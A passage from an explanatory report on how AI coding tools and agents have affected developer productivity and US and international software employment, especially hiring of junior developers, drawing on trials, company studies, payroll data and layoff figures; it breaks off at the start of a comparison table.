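METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI had made them about three times as fast, but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. The median estimate of the increase in value was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

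### Agents in companies and on GitHub

The best company study of agents comes from Microsoft. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the first full week of January 2026. They predicted how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the agents, based on the output of colleagues who never used either one. Over the next four months, the engineers merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%.

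The agents were not assigned at random, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways that affected their output only after January. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues treated October 2025 as the adoption date and found no effect, as expected if their method is sound. They also found no clear sign that the gains faded, although an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor found that the gains disappeared by the third month. All of these engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24% gain is in addition to any gain from those tools.

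Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in their own weeks without one, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days. Some of this difference may arise because people use agents most in weeks when the work suits them. Junior engineers were a little less likely than mid-level ones to try Copilot CLI, but juniors who used agents gained more, as in the older trials. The study's three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced them.

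Demirer and colleagues, whose study of GitHub developers showed much larger gains in commits than in releases, also measured the stages before commits and between commits and releases. The table shows how much each measure had risen 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted a tool. The second column covers agents that work alongside the developer, not those that work alone in the background.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
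|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Adopters of Docker, a programming tool without AI, also made 23% more commits in the long run, so part of each figure probably reflects busy people picking up new tools. Releases rose 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of the two other agents. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the increase in commits stayed fairly steady through the summer and autumn of 2025, then jumped when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November, so better models seem to have mattered more than practice.

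Extra pull requests are worth less if the code in them is bad. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared the quality of code in 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and comparable human contributors, with 90 days of follow-up. Taken together, the agents' code had fewer signs of security weaknesses than the human code, and no agent's code needed more maintenance per line. Teams undid Codex's changes half as often as people's, but Devin's 1.3 times as often. Even if each line needs no more maintenance, an agent that writes twice as many lines for the same feature leaves the team with twice as much code to maintain.

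### Whole programs in days

Companies have recently used agents for jobs far larger than anything in the trials. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days, or nearly 50,000 a day. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) by the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI bill was about $120,000 (15 cents a line), less than the median American developer earns in a year.

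Trials of one- or two-hour tasks could not have detected an ability like this. But rewriting an existing program suits AI unusually well. Nobody has to decide what to build, because the new program should do what the old one does, and the old program's tests can check whether it does. Successful rewrites also get more publicity than abandoned ones.

The estimate of a team-year or two also overstates the value of the result. GitHub could have paid a team to do the rewrite without AI. If it would never have done so, the rewrite was worth less to it than the team's time would have cost, though presumably more than $120,000 plus the engineers' time.

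Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed across the company in September 2026, the news site Infobae reported that October in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. In the third quarter, code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

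### Why more code isn't the same as more output

The same feature can take 50 lines of code or 200, and the shorter version is often better, but AI tends to produce the longer one. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, according to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher. Counting lines would have shown a large gain, even though developers were slower with AI.

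Developers also change what they work on. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five. In a day the engineer produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request. AI then cuts a pull request to one hour, and the engineer produces 4 of each. Four different measures of the same change give four answers:

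- The number of pull requests rises 5-fold.
- The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a 3-fold gain. Studies that ask how long AI-assisted work would have taken by hand measure this.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises 2.2-fold.
- The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, a 1.7-fold gain. A trial that fixes the tasks in advance comes closest to this.

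The value formula is only an assumption, but the order holds quite generally if people choose their tasks sensibly: time saved on old tasks understates the gain in value, and time saved on new tasks overstates it. The overstatement grows as people do more "Cadillac tasks", METR's term for work that people do only because AI has made it quicker.

Kwa used similar reasoning to translate Anthropic's code into output. The starting point was an earlier figure from the company, an eightfold rise in merged code per contributor between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's output is

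*Y* = *c*^*β* × *o*^(1 − *β*)

where *c* is the amount of code, *o* is everything else the researcher does, and *β* is the share of time that went into coding before AI. If *β* is one half and AI helps only with code, output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.8 times. Kwa also varied how easily code can replace other work, and the answer hardly moved. If code is a poor replacement, researchers spend less time on it, so AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times as much, and that frees many hours for other things. If code is a good replacement, researchers code nearly all day and each hour of coding has sped up less. The two cases give nearly the same gain in output.

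Kwa estimated a gain of about 2.5 times after adjusting for longer code and for AI speeding up unimportant code the most, and noted that others at METR disagree. The gain could be below 2 times if much of the code is padding or contributes little to research.

The third-quarter figure is much harder to convert into output, because it has a different baseline and the model's estimates diverge when code rises 45-fold. The simplest version of the model gives 6.7 times the output. An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between code and other work gives 3.7 times, and an elasticity of 2 gives 12 times. The 3.7 estimate would require AI to have made each hour of coding about 550 times as productive. That is hard to believe, so a good part of the additional code is probably long-winded or of little use.

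### Reviewing, testing and deciding what to build

Suppose a team at a bank submits ten changes a week and can review twelve. If agents double the number of changes submitted, the bank gets only two more a week, and the review queue grows by eight each week. Testing and release can hold up work in the same way. Such bottlenecks explain why, in the table above, changed code rises to about eight times its old amount but releases rise by only a fifth. Review also becomes harder when faulty code looks right. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of developers named AI answers that were "almost right" as their main frustration, according to Dubach, a blogger who reviewed the productivity evidence.

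A company can ease the review bottleneck by having agents review code, by checking less, or by asking its developers to write less and review more. Some Microsoft engineers already review colleagues' changes or attend meetings while an agent works. Agents that were better at testing and reviewing their own work would ease the bottleneck further. Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in the newer tools, which raised the number of pull requests by far more than their effect on code alone would predict.

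A company that codes faster still has to work out which software its customers want. Demirer and colleagues report that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The share of new apps that failed to get ten ratings within three months rose from 79% to 86%.

### The likely gain in late 2026

The best measure of output would be the value of the software a developer adds, minus the cost of AI and later repairs. Nobody has measured that directly. Among the available counts, releases come closest because users can get them, though counting releases ignores their size and quality. Merged pull requests come next, since a colleague has at least accepted the work. Lines of code and hours "saved" are the least reliable.

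Releases rose 20% with agents that work alongside the developer, and about 30% with all the tools together. Combining the 26% gain in pull requests from trials of older assistants with the 24% gain from the Microsoft study of agents gives 56% more than with no AI. The low ends of both intervals give 21%, and the high ends give 95%. This estimate is rough because the studies cover different people and tools, but it is close to the results of METR's survey, in which people put the rise in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times.

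All of these figures come from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and companies have had better models since. If the pattern with Opus 4.5 holds, the typical gain at companies whose developers use agents most days is now probably 1.5 to 2 times, the upper half of that range. For well-specified jobs like the Bun rewrite, it can be ten times or more. At Anthropic it was probably about 2.5 times in the spring and is higher now, but outsiders can't tell by how much from the code figures alone.

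## Has AI reduced the number of software jobs?

The United States probably has more software developers now than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If developers now produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as before, employers could make the same amount of software with a third to a half fewer of them, but no cut close to that size has happened. However, the number of coding jobs has grown much more slowly since ChatGPT came out, and AI is probably one of the reasons. The loss so far seems to be mainly jobs that employers would otherwise have added, perhaps several hundred thousand.

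### The slowdown since ChatGPT

The best evidence of a slowdown comes from Crane and Soto, who compared the growth of coding jobs before and after ChatGPT's release. They defined coders mainly by O*NET's programming ratings, so the group includes developers, programmers, web developers, database administrators and some scientists. In 2022 it made up 3.7% of American jobs, or about 5.7 million.

The number of coders grew about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and about 1% a year from then until early 2026. In industries where more than a tenth of the workers are coders, growth fell from about 6% a year to roughly zero.

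Coders might work in industries that ran into trouble. If a streaming company cuts every department by a tenth, its coders lose jobs along with its accountants, and AI may have nothing to do with it. To account for this, Crane and Soto calculated how fast coding jobs would have grown if coders had kept a constant share of the jobs in each industry. They averaged the growth rates of non-coding jobs across industries, giving more weight to industries that employ more coders.

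Suppose 60% of coders work for contractors, where other jobs grow by 2% a year, and 40% work for banks, where other jobs don't grow. If coding jobs grew as fast as the other jobs at each type of employer, they would rise by 1.2% a year overall. If they fall by 1.8% instead, something specific to coding jobs is lowering their growth by 3 percentage points a year.

Before ChatGPT, growth in coders' employment already trailed that of their colleagues by about 1 percentage point a year. Afterwards, the gap was 3.2 points a year larger (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 4.5 points). Over three years, a shortfall of 3% a year comes to about 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto don't treat this as the number of jobs AI has eliminated from the economy, because many would-be coders will have found other work, some of it in occupations that now involve coding.

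The gap became wide only in mid-2024. That timing fits an AI effect fairly well, since managers would have needed time to see what the models could do before changing their hiring plans. But a formal test for sudden changes found one in June 2022 instead, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that the test picked up the end of the pandemic's disruption rather than the later change, which is plausible but hard to check with data this noisy.

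Two other checks support Crane and Soto's method. The fifth of workers least exposed to AI mostly shows no comparable slowdown. And when Crane and Soto applied the method to the years 1980 to 2012, they found large losses for telephone operators and bookkeepers, whose work machines took over, but little loss for pharmacists and security guards.

The method also showed a large loss for bank tellers, but that result is less convincing. The number of tellers stayed flat while the rest of banking grew, so their share fell sharply. But cash machines made branches cheaper to run, which was one reason banks opened more of them. The method attributes the new branches to the industry's growth and only the tellers' shrinking share to the machines. Similarly, if AI has helped software companies expand, Crane and Soto's estimate leaves out the jobs that expansion created.

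The size of the estimate depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group of coders about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the results stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its estimated size of 3 points.

About a third of coders work in computer systems design, the contractors' industry, according to Crane and Soto's table, though their text puts the share at 40%. Total employment in the industry grew 3.3% a year before the pandemic and has shrunk about 1.3% a year since ChatGPT's release. But excluding this industry doesn't change the conclusion, so the slowdown isn't limited to contract work.

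### Record employment

On 31 March 2026, Bessen reported that the United States had 2.5 million software developers in February, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out, even though output per developer had grown faster since then. In *The data does not show mass unemployment*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2026) found that developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021.

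Bessen's record and Crane and Soto's slowdown are compatible, because employment that grows 1% a year still keeps setting records. The two studies also count different people. Software developers made up only 37% of Crane and Soto's coders in 2022. If the whole group grew about 1% a year, it gained roughly 180,000 people in a little over three years. If developers alone gained 400,000 over the same period, the other coding occupations must have lost about 200,000 jobs, or 6% of their total. This calculation is rough because the two counts are scaled differently, but it fits the long shift in job titles from "programmer" to "developer", which may account for some of Bessen's new developers.

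February's record may also be partly due to sampling error. The household survey covers about 60,000 households, which probably include about a thousand developers, so one month's estimate can easily be off by 100,000.

Bessen is right that AI has not made the total number of software jobs fall. But employment records can't show how many developers there would have been without AI, which Crane and Soto try to estimate. Neither study can determine whether AI reduced employment on balance, because that requires knowing how much AI contributed to the extra demand for software.

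### Job counts and vacancies in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also surveys employers, who report fewer developers than households do. The employer count rose 2%, from 1,654,440 in May 2024 to 1,687,890 in May 2025, according to bls-wages and officeblues, two websites that republish the bureau's data. That growth is slow by the standards of the 2010s.

More recent official figures cover industries rather than occupations. The table uses October figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The last row includes the four above it.

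| Industry | Jobs, October 2025 | Jobs, October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems design | 2,379,700 | 2,354,100 | −1.1% |
| Publishing, including software | 903,500 | 880,000 | −2.6% |
| Data processing, web hosting and similar | 480,700 | 454,800 | −5.4% |
| Telecommunications | 594,100 | 559,100 | −5.9% |
| Film and sound recording | 348,000 | 328,400 | −5.6% |
| Information sector as a whole | 2,853,000 | 2,734,000 | −4.2% |

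Commentators often use the information sector as a proxy for technology companies. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) reports that the sector lost 109,000 jobs in the year to November and has fallen back to its 2015 level. It attributes the decline to over-hiring during the pandemic, followed by AI. However, telecommunications, film and broadcasting account for about 70,000 of the 119,000 jobs lost in the year to October. Wolf Street also notes that many workers now do similar work at sites classified under a different industry, which lowers the sector's count without anyone losing a job.

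Computer systems design is a better guide to software jobs, though it too includes salespeople, managers and support staff. Counting the self-employed, the industry had 2.62 million jobs in both 2022 and 2023 and 2.58 million in 2025, according to *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*, a yearly series on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data site. Employment fell slowly from 2023 to 2025, by about 1% a year.

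Job advertisements have been much more volatile. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that American postings for software developers rose almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7%. But software postings had fallen by more than half in 2022 and 2023, and after the rebound they were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

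Most of the new demand is for experienced people, and junior roles have contributed little to the recovery. Senior roles made up 71% of the rise in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, with some postings in both groups. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, more than 47% of software postings in April 2026 mentioned AI somewhere.

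Indeed found that the occupations most exposed to AI lost the most job postings between May 2022 and May 2026, but generally rebounded most in the last of those four years. Agents improved and spread during the rebound, so if they had already begun to replace developers on a large scale, the most exposed occupations should have rebounded least. Postings are an imperfect measure of employment, though, because one advertisement can lead to several hires or none, and a company replacing ten people who left advertises as much as one adding ten jobs.

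The recovery also did not reach all technical work. In January 2026, software postings were up only 0.8% from a year earlier, but postings for data and analytics jobs were down 10% and those for IT systems jobs were down 14%, according to an earlier report by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026).

### The hiring boom, interest rates and taxes

AI's effect on software jobs is hard to measure because other things that affect hiring changed at about the same time. Technology companies had just finished the biggest hiring boom in their history, borrowing was becoming expensive, and a change in tax law made developers cost more to employ.

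During the pandemic, people spent more time and money online, and companies hired to keep up. As shops and restaurants reopened, people moved spending back offline, and advertising revenue at Google and Meta fell in 2022. Employment at software publishers grew more than 10% a year from February 2020 to October 2022, then stopped growing. *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?*, an article in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, found that no other industry had hired so heavily in 2022 and then cut back so sharply in 2024 and 2025. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, attributed part of the weak job market in late 2025 to overstaffing after the pandemic, CIO Dive reported.

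Crane and Soto tested how much of the slump the boom can explain. Across American industries, those that grew quickly between 2016 and 2019 tended to grow quickly after 2020 as well, though not quite as fast. Industries that employ many coders fit this pattern exactly. By mid-2025 they had about as many workers as their pre-pandemic growth would have predicted, so the boom and the slump had roughly cancelled out. The size of these industries can therefore be explained without AI, but the fall in coders' share of their staff still needs an explanation.

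Over-hiring could explain some of that too. Crane and Soto's method assumes that, without a shock to coders in particular, an industry adds and cuts jobs in all its occupations in proportion. If companies hired developers more eagerly than accountants in 2021, they may have cut them more deeply afterwards, and the method would wrongly count that as a new shock to coders. But the worst of the correction came in 2022 and 2023, while the gap between coders and their colleagues opened mainly in 2024. A correction that began two years late is possible, but AI is a more natural explanation.

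Interest rates work in a similar way. When borrowing costs almost nothing, investors will pay for software that may not earn money for ten years. After the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, such projects became harder to justify. This should mostly affect whole companies, and Crane and Soto's method removes company-wide effects. But software developers often work on the projects with the most distant returns, so higher rates may hurt them more than their colleagues.

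The tax change is the hardest of the three to rule out because it applied directly to developers' pay. Until 2022, an American company could deduct the full cost of developing software in the year it spent the money. After that, it had to spread the deduction over five years, with only a tenth in the first. A company that had $1 million in revenue and spent all of it on developers would previously have owed no tax. Under the new rule, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed 21% of the remaining $900,000, or $189,000, despite having made no profit.

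Two studies that Crane and Soto cite disagree about whether the rule reduced research spending. Crane and Soto found a slowdown of similar size among coders in industries that employ few of them, where the rule should have mattered less. This is moderate evidence that the rule does not explain the slowdown. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025, so the tax change may also have contributed to the rebound in job postings, whose timing Indeed compares with the launch of Claude Code.

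All of these explanations probably played a part, and AI may have too. The boom and interest rates best explain the collapse in vacancies in 2022 and 2023, when AI could do much less. AI is a better explanation for the decline in coding jobs relative to other jobs in the same industries from 2024, though firms may have been reacting to what they expected AI to do rather than to work it had already taken over.

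### Layoffs blamed on AI

Employers increasingly cite AI as the reason for job cuts. They announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October, according to the *Challenger Report* from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of these to AI, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026), which used the same data. In the first eleven months of the year, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of the total.

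These figures cover every occupation, and much of November's increase came from outside technology, including from consumer goods makers and insurers. Employers announced 41% fewer cuts between January and November than in the same period a year earlier, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). AI's share of the announcements has grown while the total has shrunk, possibly in part because employers have changed the reason they give for cuts.

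The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, looked into several of the best-known cases and found other causes behind all of them:

- Block, which makes the payment app Cash App, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI allowed smaller teams. The company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure, and a data scientist who resigned reported seeing very little gain in productivity from AI.
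- Snap, the maker of Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April, and its chief executive mainly cited AI. An activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and Snap had lost money every year since it went public in 2017. About 150 of the cuts fell on many different roles in its augmented reality division, an odd pattern if AI had taken over coding across the company.
- Intuit, which sells accounting software, announced about 3,000 cuts in May alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Reporters connected the two, but the chief executive said that the cuts had nothing to do with AI and were aimed at management layers and coordinating roles.

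In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounded better than financial trouble. In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. Cuts made in anticipation still reduce the number of jobs, but they are evidence of what managers expect from AI rather than of what it can do.

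Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers to tick a box on their mass-layoff notices if AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the notices. Companies may leave the box blank to avoid bad publicity, so the true share is probably higher, but it would have to be more than 100 times as high to match the 21% in the Challenger figures.

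Narayanan and Kapoor show that these three companies had other reasons to cut jobs, but a company with financial problems can also use AI to manage with fewer people. Outsiders can't separate the effect of AI from the other reasons without records of who did the work afterwards. No large software layoff in 2026 clearly came from AI taking over the developers' work. The more convincing cases are outside software and are mostly plans. For example, Procter & Gamble intends to use automation to cut its supply chain staff by 20% to 30% by 2030.

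Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on software jobs because employers can also shrink a team by not replacing people who leave.

### Other countries

Denmark has the most detailed records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, to official data on their jobs and pay. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time and had almost no effect on employment or earnings. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents were widely used, so the result is weak evidence about 2026.

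Software vacancies have rebounded outside the United States too. Indeed found that between January 2025 and June 2026 software jobs took a growing share of all postings in most of the large rich economies it compared, most consistently in the English-speaking ones, but not in Germany and France. Interest rates and pandemic hiring followed broadly similar paths in many of these countries, so the shared pattern doesn't by itself point to AI, but American tax law can't explain it.

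India might lose software jobs first, because its software-services companies do a lot of clearly specified work for foreign clients, who can ask for lower prices when AI speeds it up. Tata Consultancy Services, the largest of these companies, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 2% of its staff, or about 12,000 people, mostly middle and senior managers. Its chief executive denied that AI was the reason and blamed a mismatch of skills. As with Block and Snap, one company's explanation is weak evidence of whether AI caused the cuts.

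### How large an effect could the studies have missed?

Most American studies that compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI find no clear difference in employment. Either AI has eliminated few jobs or the studies are too imprecise to detect the losses. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) calculated how large a job loss these results rule out.

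Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI, and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. By their estimates, an hour of use saved about 22 minutes. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, total employment would have fallen by only about 2%, although occupations that use AI heavily would have lost more.

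Meng and Chen then repeated a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, with data up to early 2026. Employment had grown about 1% more in occupations more exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, with a confidence interval from about 5% less to 8% more. They converted the pessimistic end of this range into jobs lost per unit of time spent using AI, and got 0.39. The loss would be 0.36 if employers had cut a job's worth of labour for every job's worth of time that AI saved, so Meng and Chen could not rule out cuts of that size. In a second comparison, the pessimistic estimate was 0.45 and the benchmark was 0.35.

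These estimates are fragile. Meng and Chen chose parts of their method after seeing the results, and assumed that a given amount of AI use affects every occupation equally. One variant at first seemed to rule out the possibility that all the time saved became lost jobs, but no longer did after they ran far more simulations. Their broader point doesn't depend on small changes in the estimates, because an interval from −5% to +8% is too wide to distinguish a tool that eliminates no jobs from one that turns all the labour it saves into job losses.

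The Danish data are more precise. By Meng and Chen's rough conversion, they are consistent with up to about a third of the time saved having turned into lost jobs, if only young workers lost jobs.

Software should be easier to judge than the whole economy, because developers use AI far more than most workers. In trials of older assistants, developers completed 26% more pull requests. If all coders had gained that much and demand had stayed the same, employers would have needed 21% fewer of them. Crane and Soto's shortfall of 3% a year adds up to about 9% over three years, so higher demand would have offset more than half of the possible loss. But if only half of the coders had gained that much, employers would have needed about 12% fewer, and higher demand would have offset less than half of the possible loss. Deciding between these two estimates would require data on how many coders used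 AI in each of those years and how much it helped them.

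## Why are firms hiring fewer beginners, and who will become the experts?

When employers shrink a team by leaving posts empty, current staff keep their jobs but job seekers have fewer openings, which hurts beginners most because they depend most on new openings. Since 2022, American firms have hired fewer young people into work that AI can do, including software development. AI probably caused part of the decline, at least at large firms that bought coding assistants early, but the slump after the pandemic hiring boom probably caused more of it. If the decline lasts, firms may find too few experienced developers to hire in the 2030s, unless AI can do those developers' work by then.

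### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms with over 26 million workers in total. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), follows firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021. The data cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at these firms each month, and the August 2026 revision extends the series to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, using the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, and compares workers of the same age across the groups.

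Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew about 10% in the other three groups. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, and this gap has widened from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

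The employment gap for young people in exposed occupations opened because firms hired fewer newcomers, not because young workers left their employers faster. Separations have fallen since 2022 at every age, and for young workers they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those AI hardly affects.

Young software developers fit this pattern. The first version of the study, from August 2025, found that employment among developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated monthly, still showed a large decline for this age group in July 2026. Employment had fallen modestly among developers in the next-youngest groups and grown among older ones. In a follow-up note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) attribute the steep fall among young developers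 to several factors, not to AI alone.

Two results make AI a more plausible cause of the wider pattern. Anthropic classifies requests to Claude by whether people hand over the task or work on it with Claude's help. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand over tasks, and was flat or rising where they mostly use Claude as a helper. High interest rates would not obviously produce that difference. The decline was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most. In addition, leaving out all computer occupations hardly changes the results, so the technology slump can't explain the whole pattern, and the 19% applies to receptionists and accountants as much as to developers.

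### Weaknesses in the payroll evidence

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and list several reasons for caution. One is that the first months of the pandemic were unusually good for young people in exposed occupations, many of whom could work from home. By mid-2020 their employment, relative to that of young people in the least exposed occupations, was 13 percentage points above its level in 2018 and 2019. It has since fallen about 30 points. Roughly the first 13 only reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by November 2022. If the decline were just a correction, it should have ended then, but it continued for more than three years.

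Education is a bigger problem for the study. The most exposed occupations employ many graduates, so anything that hurts young graduates in general looks like an effect of AI. When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 points to 9, barely large enough to rule out chance. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, the gap was 8 points, which chance could explain. But AI may replace exactly what people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. The economists can't tell from the data which interpretation is right.

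National surveys show a weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew 13 points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group in ADP's data, but only 2 points less in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, whose confidence interval includes zero. Almost all of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, which employ most software developers, the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 23 points in ADP's data and 21 in the survey. The weaker national pattern is therefore a good reason to doubt the 19% figure for the whole economy, but not the decline in software.

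The timing also suggests that AI was not the only cause. Once the economists adjusted for each firm's overall hiring, young workers' losses became significant only in 2024, about when the gap Crane and Soto found between coders and their colleagues opened. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the adjusted estimates have since become more sensitive to choices of method.

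### A natural experiment in GitHub's contracts

To isolate AI's effect, a study needs firms that differ in when they adopted AI but not in much else. Comparing adopters with other firms doesn't work, as Raymond and Dillon show with GitHub's customers. After ChatGPT's release, the firms that bought Copilot cut their technical hiring by 10% relative to the others, yet their technical staff was about 7% larger than before, also relative to the others. Both results arose because future adopters had hired heavily in 2021, which left them with more hiring to cut and a larger staff.

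Raymond and Dillon used GitHub's contract dates to make a better comparison. All 5,414 firms in their study stored their code on GitHub before Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023. In a large firm, lawyers, security staff and the purchasing department must approve a new tool before developers can install it. These people already meet when the firm's GitHub contract comes up for its regular review, so buying Copilot then takes much less effort than starting a separate purchase. GitHub's sales records from December 2022 show when each firm's next review was due. A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore had an easy chance to buy Copilot months before a firm with a review in October, for reasons that had little to do with either firm's hiring plans.

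A year after its review, a firm was about 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than it would have been without the review. It also hired 7.6% fewer technical workers per month than firms still waiting for their reviews, with a confidence interval from almost no change to a 14% drop. Separations didn't change significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12%. Technical headcount hardly changed either. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so slower hiring takes years to show in the total.

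The 7.6% drop understates the effect of Copilot, because many of the reviewed firms would have adopted it at the same time anyway and others never did. If only 19% of firms adopted because of their review, those firms must account for the whole drop. Dividing 7.6% by 0.19 gives 40%, or 34% after allowing for compounding. With quarterly data, the estimate is 29%, which would take a typical firm from 55 technical hires a quarter to 39, but the interval runs from 61% fewer hires to 9% more. It is fairly likely that Copilot reduced hiring, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

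Raymond and Dillon checked several other explanations. Reviews before Copilot existed had no effect on hiring, so firms don't simply reset their budgets at review time. Hiring of accountants didn't fall after a review, which makes a general hiring freeze unlikely. The number of technical job advertisements fell 14%, but they stayed up no longer than before, which suggests that firms wanted fewer people and weren't struggling to find them.

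### Which hires disappeared

Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read job descriptions on LinkedIn and estimate how much of each job was coding. The estimates were 47% for software engineers, 22% for quality assurance engineers and 7% for systems engineers. The drop in hiring was clearly larger among juniors in coding-heavy roles, but not among juniors overall or in coding-heavy roles overall.

Among firms that adopted Copilot because of their review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. Hiring of experienced software engineers fell by an estimated 15%, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four most coding-heavy roles, and the estimates imply that adoption cut this share to 52%.

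Firms didn't move the work to cheaper engineers abroad either. Among the 4,509 firms that already employed people in India, technical hiring there fell, if anything, slightly more than at home, though the estimates are very imprecise. This fits the idea that the well-specified work that firms send abroad is also easy to hand to AI.

Copilot was only one cause of the slump in technical hiring, which began in March 2022, ten months before Copilot went on sale to companies. The average firm's technical hires fell 29% between 2022 and 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute 10% of this decline to Copilot if they count only the average effect of the reviews, and 51% if they assume that every adopter reacted as strongly as the firms that adopted because of reviews. The true share could lie outside that range, but even the higher estimate leaves about half of the decline, which could be due to interest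 rates, earlier over-hiring and tax changes.

The firms in the study are also large and old, 47 years on average, and the data end in June 2025, before most companies used agents. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, though the company has little to gain from a finding that coding tools reduce jobs for beginners.

### A third study, and where the three agree

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses résumés from 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms to study whether generative AI is "seniority-biased", meaning that it lowers demand for juniors compared with seniors. The study counts a firm as having adopted AI once it advertises for a "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work. After adoption, junior employment at these firms fell sharply compared with other firms,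 while senior employment hardly changed.

| Study | Who counts as a beginner | What it compares | Beginners | Experienced workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
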